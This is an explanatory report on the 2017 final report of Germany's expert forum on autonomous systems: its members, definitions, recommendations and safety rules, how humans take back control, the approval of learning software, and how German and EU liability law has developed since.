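# The 2017 report of Germany's expert forum on autonomous systems

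## How the expert forum worked and what it expected, 2015 to 2017

The Fachforum Autonome Systeme (expert forum on autonomous systems) was a group of researchers, company managers and a few consumer and trade union representatives. Between 2015 and 2017 it advised the German government on machines that can pursue a goal without step-by-step human control. Its 192-page final report, *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* (Hightech-Forum, April 2017), covers factories, transport, homes and places too dangerous for people. The group thought Germany was well placed to become the world's leading supplier of such machines, and made eight recommendations for achieving this.

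The expert forum on autonomous systems was one of eight that did detailed work for the High-Tech Forum (Hightech-Forum), which advised the federal government on its High-Tech Strategy. The government published the first such strategy, a research and innovation plan spanning all ministries, in 2006. The strategy at first concentrated on selected fields of technology and later took in broader social needs. According to the Hightech-Forum's *Gute Ideen zur Wirkung bringen* (2017), the government appointed the High-Tech Forum in 2015. Its 20 members came from business, science and, for the first time, organised civil society. Four of the expert forums dealt with aspects of the innovation system, such as small firms and public participation, and four with particular fields: autonomous systems, digital health, work and sustainable business.

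acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, coordinated the forum on autonomous systems. It had experience of the task. The interim report, the Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), refers back to acatech reports on two earlier government priority programmes, Industrie 4.0 (networked manufacturing) in 2013 and Smart Service Welt (internet-based services) in 2015.

### Members and timetable

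Henning Kagermann, acatech's president and a member of the High-Tech Forum, was the expert forum's spokesman. Six working groups wrote the report. Four each covered one field of application, and the other two worked across all four fields.

| Working group | Leader | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Norbert Gaus | Siemens |
| Road and rail transport | Kay Euler | Deutsche Bahn, the national railway |
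| Smart homes | Johannes Hauck | Hager Group, an electrical company |
| Hostile environments | Jürgen Beyerer | Fraunhofer IOSB and KIT, two research institutions |
| Enabling technologies | Wolfgang Wahlster | DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence |
| Social challenges and legal framework | Holger Brackemann | Stiftung Warentest, a consumer testing foundation |

Besides these seven authors, the Hightech-Forum report lists 74 experts. Of these, 35 came from universities and research institutes and 32 from companies. Three came from civil society: Thomas Fischer of the trade union federation DGB, and Marion Jungbluth and Johanna Kardel of the consumer federation vzbv. The other four are hard to classify, including a member of the city of Dortmund's institute for fire and rescue technology. The software company SAP alone supplied five experts. Brackemann, a consumer advocate,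 offset the imbalance a little, because his group was responsible for the chapter on society and law, the most sceptical in the report.

The research and economics ministries took part, with three officials each. The ministries for transport, labour and justice are not on the list of participants, although the recommendations extend well into their areas of responsibility. The transport ministry had its own round table on automated driving, and the government had presented a strategy on that subject in September 2015.

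The group handed its interim report to the research minister, Johanna Wanka, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair in April 2016. It finalised the text of the final report on 8 March 2017, in time for the CeBIT computer fair in Hanover, held from 20 to 24 March according to acatech and DFKI's *Zukunft der Robotik* (2017). At CeBIT, Kagermann and Reimund Neugebauer, co-chairman of the High-Tech Forum, gave Chancellor Angela Merkel the Hightech-Forum's 56-page short version, also titled *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*. Merkel was touring the fair with Wanka and the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and Wanka immediately announced a government project on the subject, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*. The long version followed at the Hannover Messe in April.

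The expert forum stated at the front of its report that the views were its own and not necessarily those of every member of the High-Tech Forum. In May 2017, however, the High-Tech Forum published condensed recommendations from all eight expert forums, and its two chairmen wrote in the foreword that all members supported them. The main proposals therefore had wider support than the report's full argument for them.

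### What counted as autonomous

The experts sorted machines into four kinds. A person steers a remote-controlled system from a distance. An assistance system supports a person who has deliberately switched it on and can override it, as driver assistance does in a car. An automated system carries out a fixed sequence of actions but cannot work out their consequences or change their order. An autonomous system receives a goal and reaches it in a way that fits the situation, without human control or detailed programming. It has to sense its surroundings, form a plan and carry it out safely.

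A demonstration that Siemens and the gripper manufacturer Schunk brought to CeBIT shows the difference between automated and autonomous systems. A conventional automated production line follows decisions that programmers made in advance for one application. In the demonstration, the order determined production, and the system itself decided how to fill it and improved its decisions by learning. Learning is central to the definition of an autonomous system because nobody can write a rule for every situation a machine might meet. Developers first train the system on real and simulated data, and variations encountered in use are then added to its knowledge.

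The report does not keep to this definition throughout. In the transport chapter, an autonomous system may be able to learn but does not have to. The chapter's table of automation levels labels fully automated trains without staff "autonomous", although a train on a closed track has little to adapt to, and the chapter names the metros of Nuremberg and Copenhagen as fully automatic systems already in service. A car, by contrast, must handle the whole journey on every type of road, at every speed and in all conditions. Chapter 8, on society, is stricter still. It uses the word only for systems that never really return control to a human, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' own basic rule that people must be able to take control back at any time. Forecasts about "autonomous systems" could therefore refer to metro trains that already ran in 2017 or to cars that nobody could yet build.

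### Four fields, and what could go wrong in them

To make their expectations concrete, the experts invented a family, the Müllers, surrounded by autonomous systems. The report opens with a day in 2030 in the life of Martha Müller, a skilled worker who assembles service robots alongside two robot co-workers, with no safety cage between her and them.

The main attraction of autonomous systems in factories was flexibility. Manufacturers tailor an automated line closely to one product, so every change takes engineers and programmers time and money. If the plant could reconfigure itself, a company could make small batches to order, close to the customer. The experts saw the workforce's reaction as the main risk, and chapter 8 gives workers a good reason to be wary. In that chapter, Martha sits on a works council, which hears that the robots log what each team member does, to the second, and that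 the employer can read the log. Nobody knows whether programmers added the logging or the robots learned it as a way to reduce accidents.

The experts expected autonomous road vehicles to reduce accidents and give new freedom to people who cannot drive, such as the very old, the disabled and children. They also expected more traffic, or at least could not rule it out. Driverless taxis on demand would be comfortable and open to people who now stay at home, so total traffic might grow even if each trip became more efficient. The taxis would also compete with buses and trains. With fewer passengers, public transport might become more expensive, run less often or need more subsidy. In Chapter 8 the experts mention a possible remedy, city road charges that vary with time, distance and vehicle use, but their eight general recommendations include only research into such rebound effects.

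Smart homes were expected to reduce energy use and help older people live independently at home for longer. The Hightech-Forum report describes a dilemma in their use for care. To work more efficiently, a care system has to act more often without consulting the resident, who then decides less. Giving the resident more say makes the system more prone to error. In the report's example, Martha's mother-in-law has dementia, and the family has little time for her. The house plays her music, reads audiobooks aloud and tells her where the others are. She gets used to it surprisingly fast, but then asks more and more often for her family to be there in person. The experts concluded that nobody should be subject to an autonomous system's decisions against their will. They admitted that a person's will is hard to establish when their mental capacity is limited, which weakens the rule for the people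 who most need it.

The fourth field, hostile environments, covers the deep sea, space, disaster zones and the dismantling of nuclear power stations. Machines can go where a person would be hurt, but these places are also the hardest for machines to work in because they are unstructured and change quickly. A rescue robot may injure the victim it touches, and a malfunction during dismantling may pollute the surroundings. The market was also doubtful, because a relatively safe country like Germany needs few such robots and poorer countries may not be able to pay for them. The experts said little about military use except that it raises much graver ethical doubts than clearing up after an accident.

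### Growth and jobs

The Hightech-Forum interim report quotes a 2013 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that advanced robotics and partly or fully autonomous vehicles could be worth 1.9 to 6.4 trillion dollars a year worldwide by 2025. In the acatech and DFKI press release before CeBIT, Wahlster cited model calculations that artificial intelligence would add more than 1 trillion euros to German gross value added by 2035. The forum was more cautious in its final report. It conceded that no targeted, comparative studies of the market for autonomous systems existed and recommended commissioning one. As evidence of German leadership in self-driving cars, it noted that German carmakers and suppliers had filed 58 percent of the patent applications on autonomous driving since 2010. Patent applications are a fair measure of inventive effort, but they do not show who will sell the cars, and the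 experts themselves thought Asian and American producers might catch up.

The experts acknowledged in the summary that nobody can reliably predict how much human labour the machines will replace. In Chapter 8, they explained why earlier experience might not apply. After the steam engine or the railway, workers who lost their jobs eventually found others, and cheaper production can raise demand enough to create new work. But autonomous systems cut labour needs in all industries at once, so there may be too few growing sectors to employ the people who lose their jobs. Companies may also share machines or rent them as needed, which would reduce the demand for equipment and for workers to build it. In response, the experts recommended that Germany export autonomous systems as well as use them.

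Forecasts differed on which workers would suffer. Some researchers predicted polarisation, in which jobs at the top and bottom survive while automation removes routine work in the middle, where Germany's skilled workers are employed. The experts contrasted this with a 2015 study by a team at the University of Hohenheim. The team held that the distinction between routine and non-routine work does not fit German conditions, and built an index of how far a job requires people to cope with complexity and the unexpected. Production jobs scored above average, so the team concluded that skilled workers were well prepared for Industrie 4.0. But the index describes what workers can handle, and employers may still need fewer of them. Other studies that the experts cited forecast losses among master craftsmen, technicians and graduates as well.

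### The eight recommendations

The experts wanted the government to take up all eight in a single strategic future project, the name for a priority programme under the High-Tech Strategy:

1. Start a public dialogue early and keep it going for the long term.
2. Fund research on key technologies and on their consequences for society.
3. Build up expertise in machine learning, and make training data available.
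4. Draw up a roadmap for technical standards and review certification.
5. Develop a legal framework that is compatible with international rules.
6. Find out what will change in work, training and further education.
7. Bring research and industry together in innovation labs and demonstration projects.
8. Adapt data protection and IT security rules.

The sixth is the least specific. It calls for a detailed investigation of the effects on employment and training, and for roadmaps showing how workers can acquire the skills that the report's use cases require. It sets no deadline and names nobody to do the work. This is odd, because elsewhere in the report the experts had already concluded that further training is by far the most important way to protect jobs. They are also more definite in the production chapter, where they ask companies to develop new working models with unions and employers'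 associations and to involve employees when they introduce the technology. One possible explanation is that the High-Tech Forum had a separate expert forum on work, which was preparing a training strategy.

The stated aim of the first recommendation is to promote public acceptance of autonomous systems through information and debate about their opportunities, limits and risks. The government should make clear how widely people must use a system before it improves safety, the environment or efficiency, and should be just as open about the dangers. In the German text, this dialogue "can" begin while ministries are still planning large funding programmes, an idea borrowed from the expert forum on participation. The English translation has it begin immediately.

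The recommendation rests on an assumption, stated outright in the transport section of the summary, that communication and information will raise acceptance. Chapter 8 gives reasons to doubt this. It first separates two questions about acceptance, whether people *will* accept a technology and whether they *should*. Surveys can address only the first, and only for the present, because respondents have never lived with the machines, which will themselves change people's circumstances. Present approval therefore cannot rule out later conflict, and present worries may fade once people want what the technology offers. In a society with many different values, individual likes and dislikes also do not add up to one consistent picture that could guide everyone. Once politicians and the media start arguing over survey results, their debate can itself shift opinion.

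The authors thought acceptance research could help companies and politicians reduce the risks of innovation, but they held that a good deal would depend on whether users trust the institutions that regulate autonomous systems. The argument about trust is the better one, and it changes the purpose of a dialogue. A dialogue meant to promote acceptance fails if the public listens and still objects. The experts did not really see such objections as a failure, since they also wrote that society can and must set limits where the risks outweigh the opportunities. Kagermann took a similar line at CeBIT, where, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, he placed the autonomy of technology below that of human beings. Yet the first recommendation offers no way for a dialogue to end in a refusal, and none of the eight recommendations directly addresses trust in regulators.

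### Two forecasts that events have tested

The experts expected autonomous systems to bring manufacturing back from low-wage countries, and the summary of the Hightech-Forum report presents this as already happening in sportswear, luxury goods, food and furniture. Chapter 8 describes one example, the "Speedfactory" of the sportswear company Adidas in Ansbach, Bavaria, where computer-controlled 3D printers made the soles and robots assembled the uppers. The goal was a high-quality running shoe fitted to the individual customer, at a lower price than labour-intensive factories abroad could offer. The chapter calls the plant iconic and suggests that the model might be a key to keeping Germany competitive. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would end production in Ansbach by April 2020 and use the technology at suppliers in Asia, the opposite of the move the experts had forecast. The closure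 removed the chapter's only example, though it does not refute the general idea.

The second forecast was more accurate. The experts expected highly automated cars to be on the market from 2020. Drivers of these cars may stop watching the road under certain conditions but must take over when the system prompts them, with enough time to do so. Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system in Germany in May 2022, about two years later than forecast. It worked only on motorways and at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant dense traffic. This is still far from the Müllers' world, where only autonomous vehicles may use the roads in the capital city.

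## Safety, human control and research in the 2017 report

The Mercedes system depends on a driver who can take over when the car reaches its limits. The expert forum wanted a similar arrangement for every autonomous system, including those in factories and homes, and built it into a general "reference architecture". This template sets out the parts an autonomous machine needs and how they connect, but leaves the engineering to manufacturers. The Hightech-Forum report presents it as a draft that researchers and industry worked out together in Wolfgang Wahlster's working group on enabling technologies.

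### The parts of the machine

Wahlster had outlined the core two years earlier with Frank Kirchner, who ran DFKI's robotics centre. In *Autonome Systeme*, Wahlster and Kirchner (2015) described an autonomous system as having three components: sensors, artificial intelligence, and actuators, which are devices such as motors and brakes that act on the surroundings. The sensors register the state of the surroundings, the AI works out a plan, and the actuators carry it out, which changes that state. This loop repeats until the system has reached all its goals.

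The 2017 version keeps the loop but divides the middle component, which it calls "self-regulation", into four layers. It also adds stores of knowledge and arrangements for human control. Wahlster explained the parts in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Grundlage autonomer Systeme*, mostly with examples from driving.

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and interpretation | Combines sensor signals and identifies objects and situations | A car detects a siren and a blue light behind it and has to clear a lane |
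| Learning and reasoning | Extends the system's knowledge from data and draws conclusions | A network trained on camera images produces steering commands on a country road |
| Planning and plan recognition | Finds actions that lead to the goal, and infers the goals of others | A car on a slip road speeds up and indicates left, so it probably wants to merge |
| Communication and collaboration | Exchanges information with people and machines, and directs the actuators | Workers and robots divide an assembly job according to their skills |
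| Knowledge bases | Store past events, conversations, successful plans, and models of the world and of users | The system adapts a stored plan to a familiar problem |
| Operator controls | Let the operator correct or stop the system, if possible in real time | The operator sees a fault developing and intervenes |
| Technical fallback level | Takes over when the autonomous functions fail | A backup mechanism or radio remote control brings the vehicle to a safe state and sends an alarm |

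An autonomous system's knowledge bases are never complete, and the system has to correct and extend them throughout its service life. They also have to include the system's own limits. In Wahlster's example, a drone should warn its operator that the wind is too strong for the flight.

An autonomous system also has to act on incomplete or ambiguous information. A self-driving car approaching a green light at roadworks has no information about when the light will turn red. If a sign reads "80 when wet", it may be unclear whether light summer rain counts. In fog, the camera may indicate a motorcycle and the radar a car with a broken rear light. The designers therefore wanted the architecture to include methods from probability and decision theory, so that a system could weigh the possibilities instead of waiting for certainty.

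### A boy runs into the road

In the story that opens the report, Martha Müller is riding to work in a driverless shuttle when a boy runs out between parked cars. An oncoming autonomous vehicle with a better view detects him early and warns the shuttle, which brakes in time. Martha looks up briefly and goes back to her book.

In the architecture, the warning arrives through the channel for communication with the surroundings, and the perception layer combines it with signals from the shuttle's own sensors. Plan recognition estimates where the boy is heading. Wahlster illustrates this problem with a pedestrian at a zebra crossing who may be about to cross or may be waiting for someone. The planner then compares braking, swerving and driving on.

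Suppose the system estimates a 5 percent chance that the boy will enter the shuttle's path, and braking would certainly avoid a collision. Braking is then the better choice if hitting him would be more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which it plainly would be. The actuators apply the brakes. On the next pass through the loop, the sensors check whether the road is clear, and if it is, the planner resumes the route to the factory. The system stores the incident in its episodic memory, a record of past events from which it can learn.

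There may not be time for all of this in an emergency, so Wahlster also provided for a reactive layer. He thought trained networks were especially attractive for this layer because they turn sensor signals into commands without first making a plan.

Chapter 8 of the report contains a grimmer version of the scene. Late at night, a drunk man steps into the road from behind a parked lorry. There is no oncoming vehicle to send a warning, and braking alone would not prevent a collision. The Müllers' car swerves into the empty opposite lane and hits a parked car, and Martha is hurt. In the earlier scene, the boy was saved partly by luck, because an oncoming vehicle with the right equipment happened to be there. Many road users on ordinary streets will have no transmitter, so a shuttle must be safe even when no one warns it.

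### The basic safety rules

The experts expected society to work out many of the ethical questions only gradually. To begin with, they thought, five rules would be enough:

- Protecting people comes before protecting animals and things.
- If injury to people is unavoidable, the risk of injury should be as low as possible.
- The system must not discriminate against any group.
- People must be able to take back control at any time.
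- There must be a traceable record of any malfunction.

The first rule justifies hitting the parked car to spare the drunk man. The second is harder to apply, because the car moved some of the danger from him to Martha. If he would probably have died and she was likely to suffer only minor injuries, the swerve reduced the expected harm. But the rule does not settle whether a passenger should have to bear a risk somebody else created. Chapter 8 acknowledges this difficulty. A human driver reacts by instinct, whereas a programmer has to choose in advance, and according to the chapter the public was likely to find that disturbing. The chapter also predicts that it would be a long time before software could distinguish much more than whether one person or several were in the way.

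German law has since adopted part of this list. The 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it from weighing one life against another based on personal characteristics.

In chapter 8, the rules are a provisional code for autonomous vehicles. The summary applies the same list to autonomous systems in general, including care systems and robots on the seabed. Most of the rules work well enough for this wider range of systems, but the one about taking back control does not.

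### Why switching off is not enough

The technology chapter rules out a plain emergency stop as the answer to a problem, because stopping can create a new danger. A saw or a press is usually safe when it stands still, but a car that switches itself off in the fast lane of a motorway is not, nor is a care robot that stops while lifting a patient. The chapter requires an orderly handover and says that the system must prevent any abrupt transfer or loss of control.

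Chapter 8 is consistent with this view even though it asks for an emergency stop in all autonomous systems, because it defines the stop by its result, a reasonably safe state. Depending on the situation, the system might reach that state by returning control to a person, switching to another operating programme or shutting down. Both chapters reject a machine that simply stops working and leaves people to deal with the consequences.

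The experts accepted that a system may itself initiate a handover of control to a person, provided the person knows in advance that this can happen and has enough time to prepare. Wahlster described a car approaching an area for which it lacks a sufficiently detailed map. The car tells the passengers that somebody must take over in three minutes, shows the area on a screen and gives the reason. If time allows, they can ask questions. The software should also take account of how attentive the person is, because somebody absorbed in a film needs longer than somebody watching the road. The person must also be able to hand control back, so that the car can resume driving once the person has dealt with the obstacle. In a factory, a worker called away from the bench might hand a task to a robot, and may first have to teach it the job.

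Three minutes is enough time to deal with a gap in the map, but it doesn't help with the boy between the parked cars. The fallback level has to cover such cases, and the report and Wahlster describe it differently. In the report, the system switches to conventional operation, without its autonomous functions, when it cannot cope and, if necessary, during a handover. This is a sensible precaution in a car with an attentive driver, but conventional operation means very little in a shuttle with no driver. Wahlster's description, in which a backup mechanism or a remote operator brings the vehicle to a safe state, suits driverless vehicles better.

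The experts added the condition that manufacturers may not use the emergency stop to escape responsibility when their system meets an unfamiliar situation. Without that condition, a company could sell a car that returns control a second before a crash and then blame the driver. Liability law separately determines who pays for the damage, but the condition already gives manufacturers a reason to design systems that hand over control rarely and early.

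### Can people always take back control?

Chapter 8 reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that never really return control, so an autonomous system by definition breaks the rule about taking back control. According to the chapter, such machines give people independence, but in exchange people give up some of their own power to decide.

Driverless taxis illustrate the conflict. The experts meant them above all for people who cannot drive, and handing those passengers the wheel would be absurd. Under Chapter 8, passengers can only choose the destination and trigger a kind of emergency halt. This is much weaker control than driving, but it may be all that a passenger needs, and taxi passengers today have little more.

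The right to take back control is harder to apply in medicine and nursing, where the experts conceded that leaving it unrestricted could defeat the purpose of the system. They gave no example, but one might be a confused resident who falls and tells a smart home to cancel the ambulance it has called. The resident might die if the system obeyed, but refusing would violate the right to take back control, and perhaps also the experts' principle that nobody should be subject to a machine's decisions against their will. The experts left the matter to public debate and eventual regulation.

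In some places, an operator cannot take control of a machine because no signal reaches it. Wahlster and Kirchner pointed out that deep-sea robots have to work over long distances with very little communication bandwidth, which is one reason to make them autonomous.

The rule would be easier to defend if the experts had specified who may take back which kind of control. The transport chapter does raise the question of whether a higher authority should be able to intervene in vehicles, perhaps through a virtual emergency button. For driverless vehicles on German roads, the 2021 act protects human control as a power to stop the vehicle. A human "technical supervisor", who need not be on board, must be able to deactivate it at any time.

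### Checking a plan and checking a network

The machine will still make most decisions, whoever has the power to intervene, so the experts also cared about how it makes them. The technology chapter argues that formal planning makes autonomous behaviour safer and easier to judge legally than learning alone does, and calls such planning almost indispensable for self-driving cars.

A planner starts from a written model of the world, which contains the current state, the available actions, the goal, and limits such as deadlines and safety requirements. It simulates the results of different sequences of actions and picks one that reaches the goal. The number of sequences grows quickly. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to focus on the most promising sequences.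 Because the model and the limits are explicit, engineers can restrict the machine's decisions before it goes into service, and investigators can reconstruct them afterwards. This is harder with a neural network, which stores what it has learned in a great many numerical weights, because an inspector can't read a rule from any of them.

Wahlster proposed combining machine learning with planning. A trained network would suggest actions, a step he compared to intuition, and a planner would then simulate their consequences. He wrote that learning alone cannot guarantee safe behaviour, but that the planner makes it possible to check and explain the network's suggestions.

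The argument is sound but incomplete, because the safety of a plan depends on the accuracy of the model of the surroundings behind it. According to the report, machines recognise objects mostly by learned methods. If the network fails to detect the boy, the planner can prove that driving on is safe only in a model that leaves him out. With planning, the network's perception has to be checked instead of its decisions. This is still an improvement, because it is easier to test whether a system detects pedestrians than whether it always behaves well.

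By 2025 and 2026, developers had gone much further with learning than the chapter recommended. Since 2024 Tesla's driver-assistance software has relied on networks trained end to end, from camera images to driving commands. Waymo's robotaxis also use large learned models to generate their path, but separate onboard software checks it. Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a conventional safety system. The Waymo and Nvidia designs are close to Wahlster's combination of a network that proposes and a second component that checks, although the checker need not be a classical planner. Carmakers remain divided on the larger claim that learning would need formal planning beside it.

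### Approving software that keeps changing

Germany traditionally approves each type of car once and then has individual vehicles inspected regularly for wear, on the assumption that they otherwise still match the approved type. Chapter 8 points out that a car that learns while driving breaks this assumption, because its software may be different every month. Approving the learning algorithm instead would probably not cover everything the car later learned, and manufacturers would have to disclose their full source code to the authorities. The chapter concludes that authorities would probably have to monitor autonomous vehicles continuously in service to catch harmful developments. It also calls for a discussion of how much manufacturers should reveal about what their systems learn.

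Damm and Kalmar wrote in *Autonome Systeme* (2017) that the safety standards of the time effectively excluded learning during operation, because it is hardly possible to show that a system is still safe after a change. Developers therefore froze their neural networks after training. Of the four classes of automated system that Damm and Kalmar described, only the most advanced, which extends its own abilities without supervision, learns during operation, and no such system existed yet. Freezing a network gives an authority a fixed version to test, but they added that a complex network can still respond unpredictably to the huge range of possible inputs.

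Cars did come to run on changing software, though mainly in steps that the manufacturer controls. A company collects data from its vehicles, trains a new version and sends it out as an update. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to run a certified process for updates and to check before each release whether the new software affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or reach a safe state.

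EU Regulation 2022/1426 adds the monitoring that the experts had expected for fully automated vehicles, but divides the work differently. Manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform in service and report safety-critical events, while the authorities examine the manufacturers' safety management and reports. This is more practical than having officials follow every car, but it makes public oversight depend heavily on what companies record and how honestly they report it.

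### Research, standards and test sites

Four of the experts' eight recommendations were meant to supply the technology and tests that all this requires. None of them specifies a funding amount or a deadline.

The second recommendation is a research programme on enabling technologies. It first lists infrastructure, namely 5G mobile networks with minimal delay, computing power in data centres and close to the user, and high-resolution maps. Delay matters for a warning like the one about the boy, because a shuttle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a second. The programme was also to cover cooperation between people and machines, engineering methods, and the social effects of the technology, from users' needs to the labour market.

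Its most demanding item is traceability, the ability to follow how a system reached a decision. The experts thought this necessary for safety and public acceptance. Wahlster wanted a complete record of inputs, outputs and internal steps, so that investigators could determine who was at fault in an accident and engineers could prevent the next one. He and Kirchner had already proposed a long-term memory that would work like a black box. Damm and Kalmar report that the European Parliament asked for a black box in advanced robots in February 2017. Such a recording helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but with a large neural network they may be able to replay a decision exactly and still not know the reason for it.

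In their third recommendation, on machine learning and the data it needs, the experts asked the government to commission existing big-data centres to supply training data, and to encourage public authorities, associations and companies to release anonymised data. The recommendation also covers research on planning, especially on systems that must work reliably for long periods, move between levels of autonomy or combine human and machine abilities. Planning was a traditional strength of German AI research, so the experts' own institutes stood to benefit. In the technology chapter, the experts also asked for basic software components that everyone could use, open source and free of licence fees where possible.

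The fourth covers standards and certification. An autonomous machine typically contains modules from suppliers in several countries, and parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. The experts therefore wanted conformity assessment to cover functional safety, IT security, compatibility, and legal and ethical requirements. They also wanted a roadmap towards common global standards and a review of existing safety rules. For example, they wanted the EU's Machinery Directive checked for machines that have no operator but work with a human.

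The experts proposed a shared simulation environment with standard interfaces for testing and certifying many kinds of autonomous system. Engineers could run the scene with the boy thousands of times, varying his speed or the light, without endangering anyone. But a simulator tests only the situations that somebody has thought to model, and the unfamiliar ones are the most worrying. The experts also hoped to use the simulator to check whether machines behave ethically. That would first require turning the five basic rules into measurable criteria, which the report does not attempt.

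The seventh recommendation concerns putting research into practice. Innovation labs would help companies adopt the technology, beginning with fields such as human-robot collaboration and hostile environments, and demonstration projects would involve users and other social groups. The experts also wanted support for a common standard for control handovers, most urgently in cars. The case for a standard is strong, because drivers should not have to learn new warning signals when they change cars. In the chapter on hostile environments, the experts also asked for public money to develop rescue robots and machines for radioactive sites, to make up for the small German market. These machines would be partly for export to countries that often need them but cannot build them.

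All these proposals assume that outsiders cannot tamper with the machines. On IT security, the eighth recommendation calls for protecting vehicles, robots and the networks around them, with the basic requirement that the data controlling an autonomous system always be available and valid. The boy's rescue depended on both, since the shuttle would have had only its own sensors if the warning had been blocked, and a forged warning could make it brake hard in front of a lorry. The experts called security a task for the whole of society and asked what the state could do together with private service providers, but did not answer the question. They were firmer about cars in chapter 8, where they wrote that nobody could define the necessary safeguards without the car industry, but that the industry should not define them alone. UN Regulation 155, the companion to the rules on updates, now requires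 manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

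## Liability for damage in the 2017 report and in law since

Even a secure and properly approved machine will sometimes cause damage, and somebody has to pay for it. Chapter 8 of the Hightech-Forum report illustrates this problem with a minor accident. Martha's husband, Mr Müller, stops in front of a public car park, gets out and starts the car's parking function from his smartwatch. The system fails, and the car drives slowly into a parked vehicle without braking. Müller cannot tell how or why it happened. When he returns from his appointment, a tow truck has taken the car to a workshop, because the car sent the necessary information to its manufacturer. Müller is angry with his "defective" car and assumes he will not have to pay for the damage.

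### Who paid under the law of 2017

Under German law at the time, he was almost right. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, was liable for damage from its operation even when not at fault. Every keeper therefore had to carry liability insurance, and the injured party could claim directly from the insurer. If repairs to the parked car cost 3,000 euros, its owner would receive the full amount from Müller's insurer without having to show what had gone wrong. Müller would pay nothing at first, but his premium would probably rise. The experts saw this as a form of solidarity, because premiums spread the cost of accidents over all keepers.

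The owner of the parked car could also have sued the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act of 1989. That act did not require fault either, but the claimant had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect had caused the damage. An expert examination of the software could easily cost more than the repair. Even a successful claimant would have received only 2,500 euros, because the act deducted 500 euros from claims for property damage. Müller's insurer could in principle have recovered its money from the manufacturer, but it would have had to prove the same things. Motorists would therefore probably have paid for the manufacturer's mistake through their premiums.

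### The case for making manufacturers pay

The experts expected fewer accidents overall, but expected technical failure to cause a larger share of them. They argued in chapter 8 that drivers and keepers must be relieved of responsibility as automation increases. They suggested giving injured people direct claims against manufacturers, reversing the burden of proof for autonomous vehicles, or both.

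The proposal for direct claims needs some interpretation because, as the chapter acknowledges, injured people could already sue a manufacturer over a defect. A new claim would help them only if they no longer had to prove a defect. The manufacturer would then owe the 3,000 euros simply because its car had been driving itself, much as the keeper does now. If the burden of proof were reversed instead, the manufacturer could avoid paying by showing that the car was sound or that something else had caused the collision. In Müller's case nobody can find the cause, so the manufacturer would have to pay under either proposal. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses an unexplained case, and the experts wanted the manufacturer to bear it.

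The best argument for this view is that the manufacturer controls both the risk and the evidence. In the story, Müller only starts the parking function. The manufacturer designed the software, may maintain it for years, and receives information about the accident before Müller comes back. If it has to pay for failures, it also has a financial reason to prevent them.

But the chapter goes too far when it suggests moving away from keeper liability altogether. The existing system works well for victims, who can identify the keeper from the number plate and don't have to find out whether a person or a computer was driving. It would be better to make it easier for the keeper's insurer to recover the money from the manufacturer after it has paid the victim.

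### A weaker recommendation

The fifth of the eight general recommendations, which covers the legal framework, contains neither proposal. It calls only for clarifying the liability of manufacturers, operators and users and for checking whether the law needs changing. It is similarly cautious about software updates, although chapter 8 calls for binding duties. The recommendation begins with the competitive advantage of Germany's key industries and proposes drawing up rules in close consultation with them.

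The English version is weaker still, because it calls existing rules on product safety and liability "often perfectly adequate" for new technologies. The German text says only that such rules are often relevant to them, which leaves open whether they are adequate. An English-speaking reader of the recommendations could easily conclude that the experts saw little need for reform. The recommendation may be weaker than chapter 8 because a consumer advocate led the group responsible for that chapter, whereas the recommendations had to suit the whole forum, which included many company representatives.

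### Road traffic law has kept the keeper liable

The government's bill to allow highly automated driving, dated 20 February 2017, was already before parliament when the experts finalised their text more than two weeks later. The act took effect in June. It kept the vehicle's keeper liable and doubled the maximum compensation for accidents caused by an automated driving function, to 10 million euros for death and injury and 2 million for property damage. It created no new claim against manufacturers and did not change the burden of proof in product liability cases, so on this point it departed from chapter 8 of the report.

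That act would not have allowed Müller's parking manoeuvre, because it still required a driver who could take over. The 2021 act on autonomous driving allows driverless operation in approved areas. In November 2022 the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a garage at Stuttgart Airport, the closest real counterpart to the Müller case. The keeper is still liable, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

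In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) praised this arrangement for protecting accident victims without gaps. It said the greatest remaining challenges in bringing such cars to market were dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers and aligning German law with the EU's new rules on AI. Chapter 8 of the 2017 report had already raised the question of how manufacturers should share the cost. Courts have had few opportunities to answer it, because hardly any of these vehicles are on the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering their highly automated systems, citing high costs and low demand.

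### The new product liability law

The bigger change comes from the EU's Product Liability Directive of October 2024, which replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A correction published in May 2026, the EU's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, settled that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

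Germany is implementing it with a new Product Liability Act, the first full reform since 1989. The cabinet adopted the bill on 17 December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The Bundestag passed it in the week of 8 October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the act applies from 9 December. Cars sold before then remain under the old law, so most claims will follow the 1989 rules for years.

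The directive leaves the basic burden of proof with the claimant but eases it considerably. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

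If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

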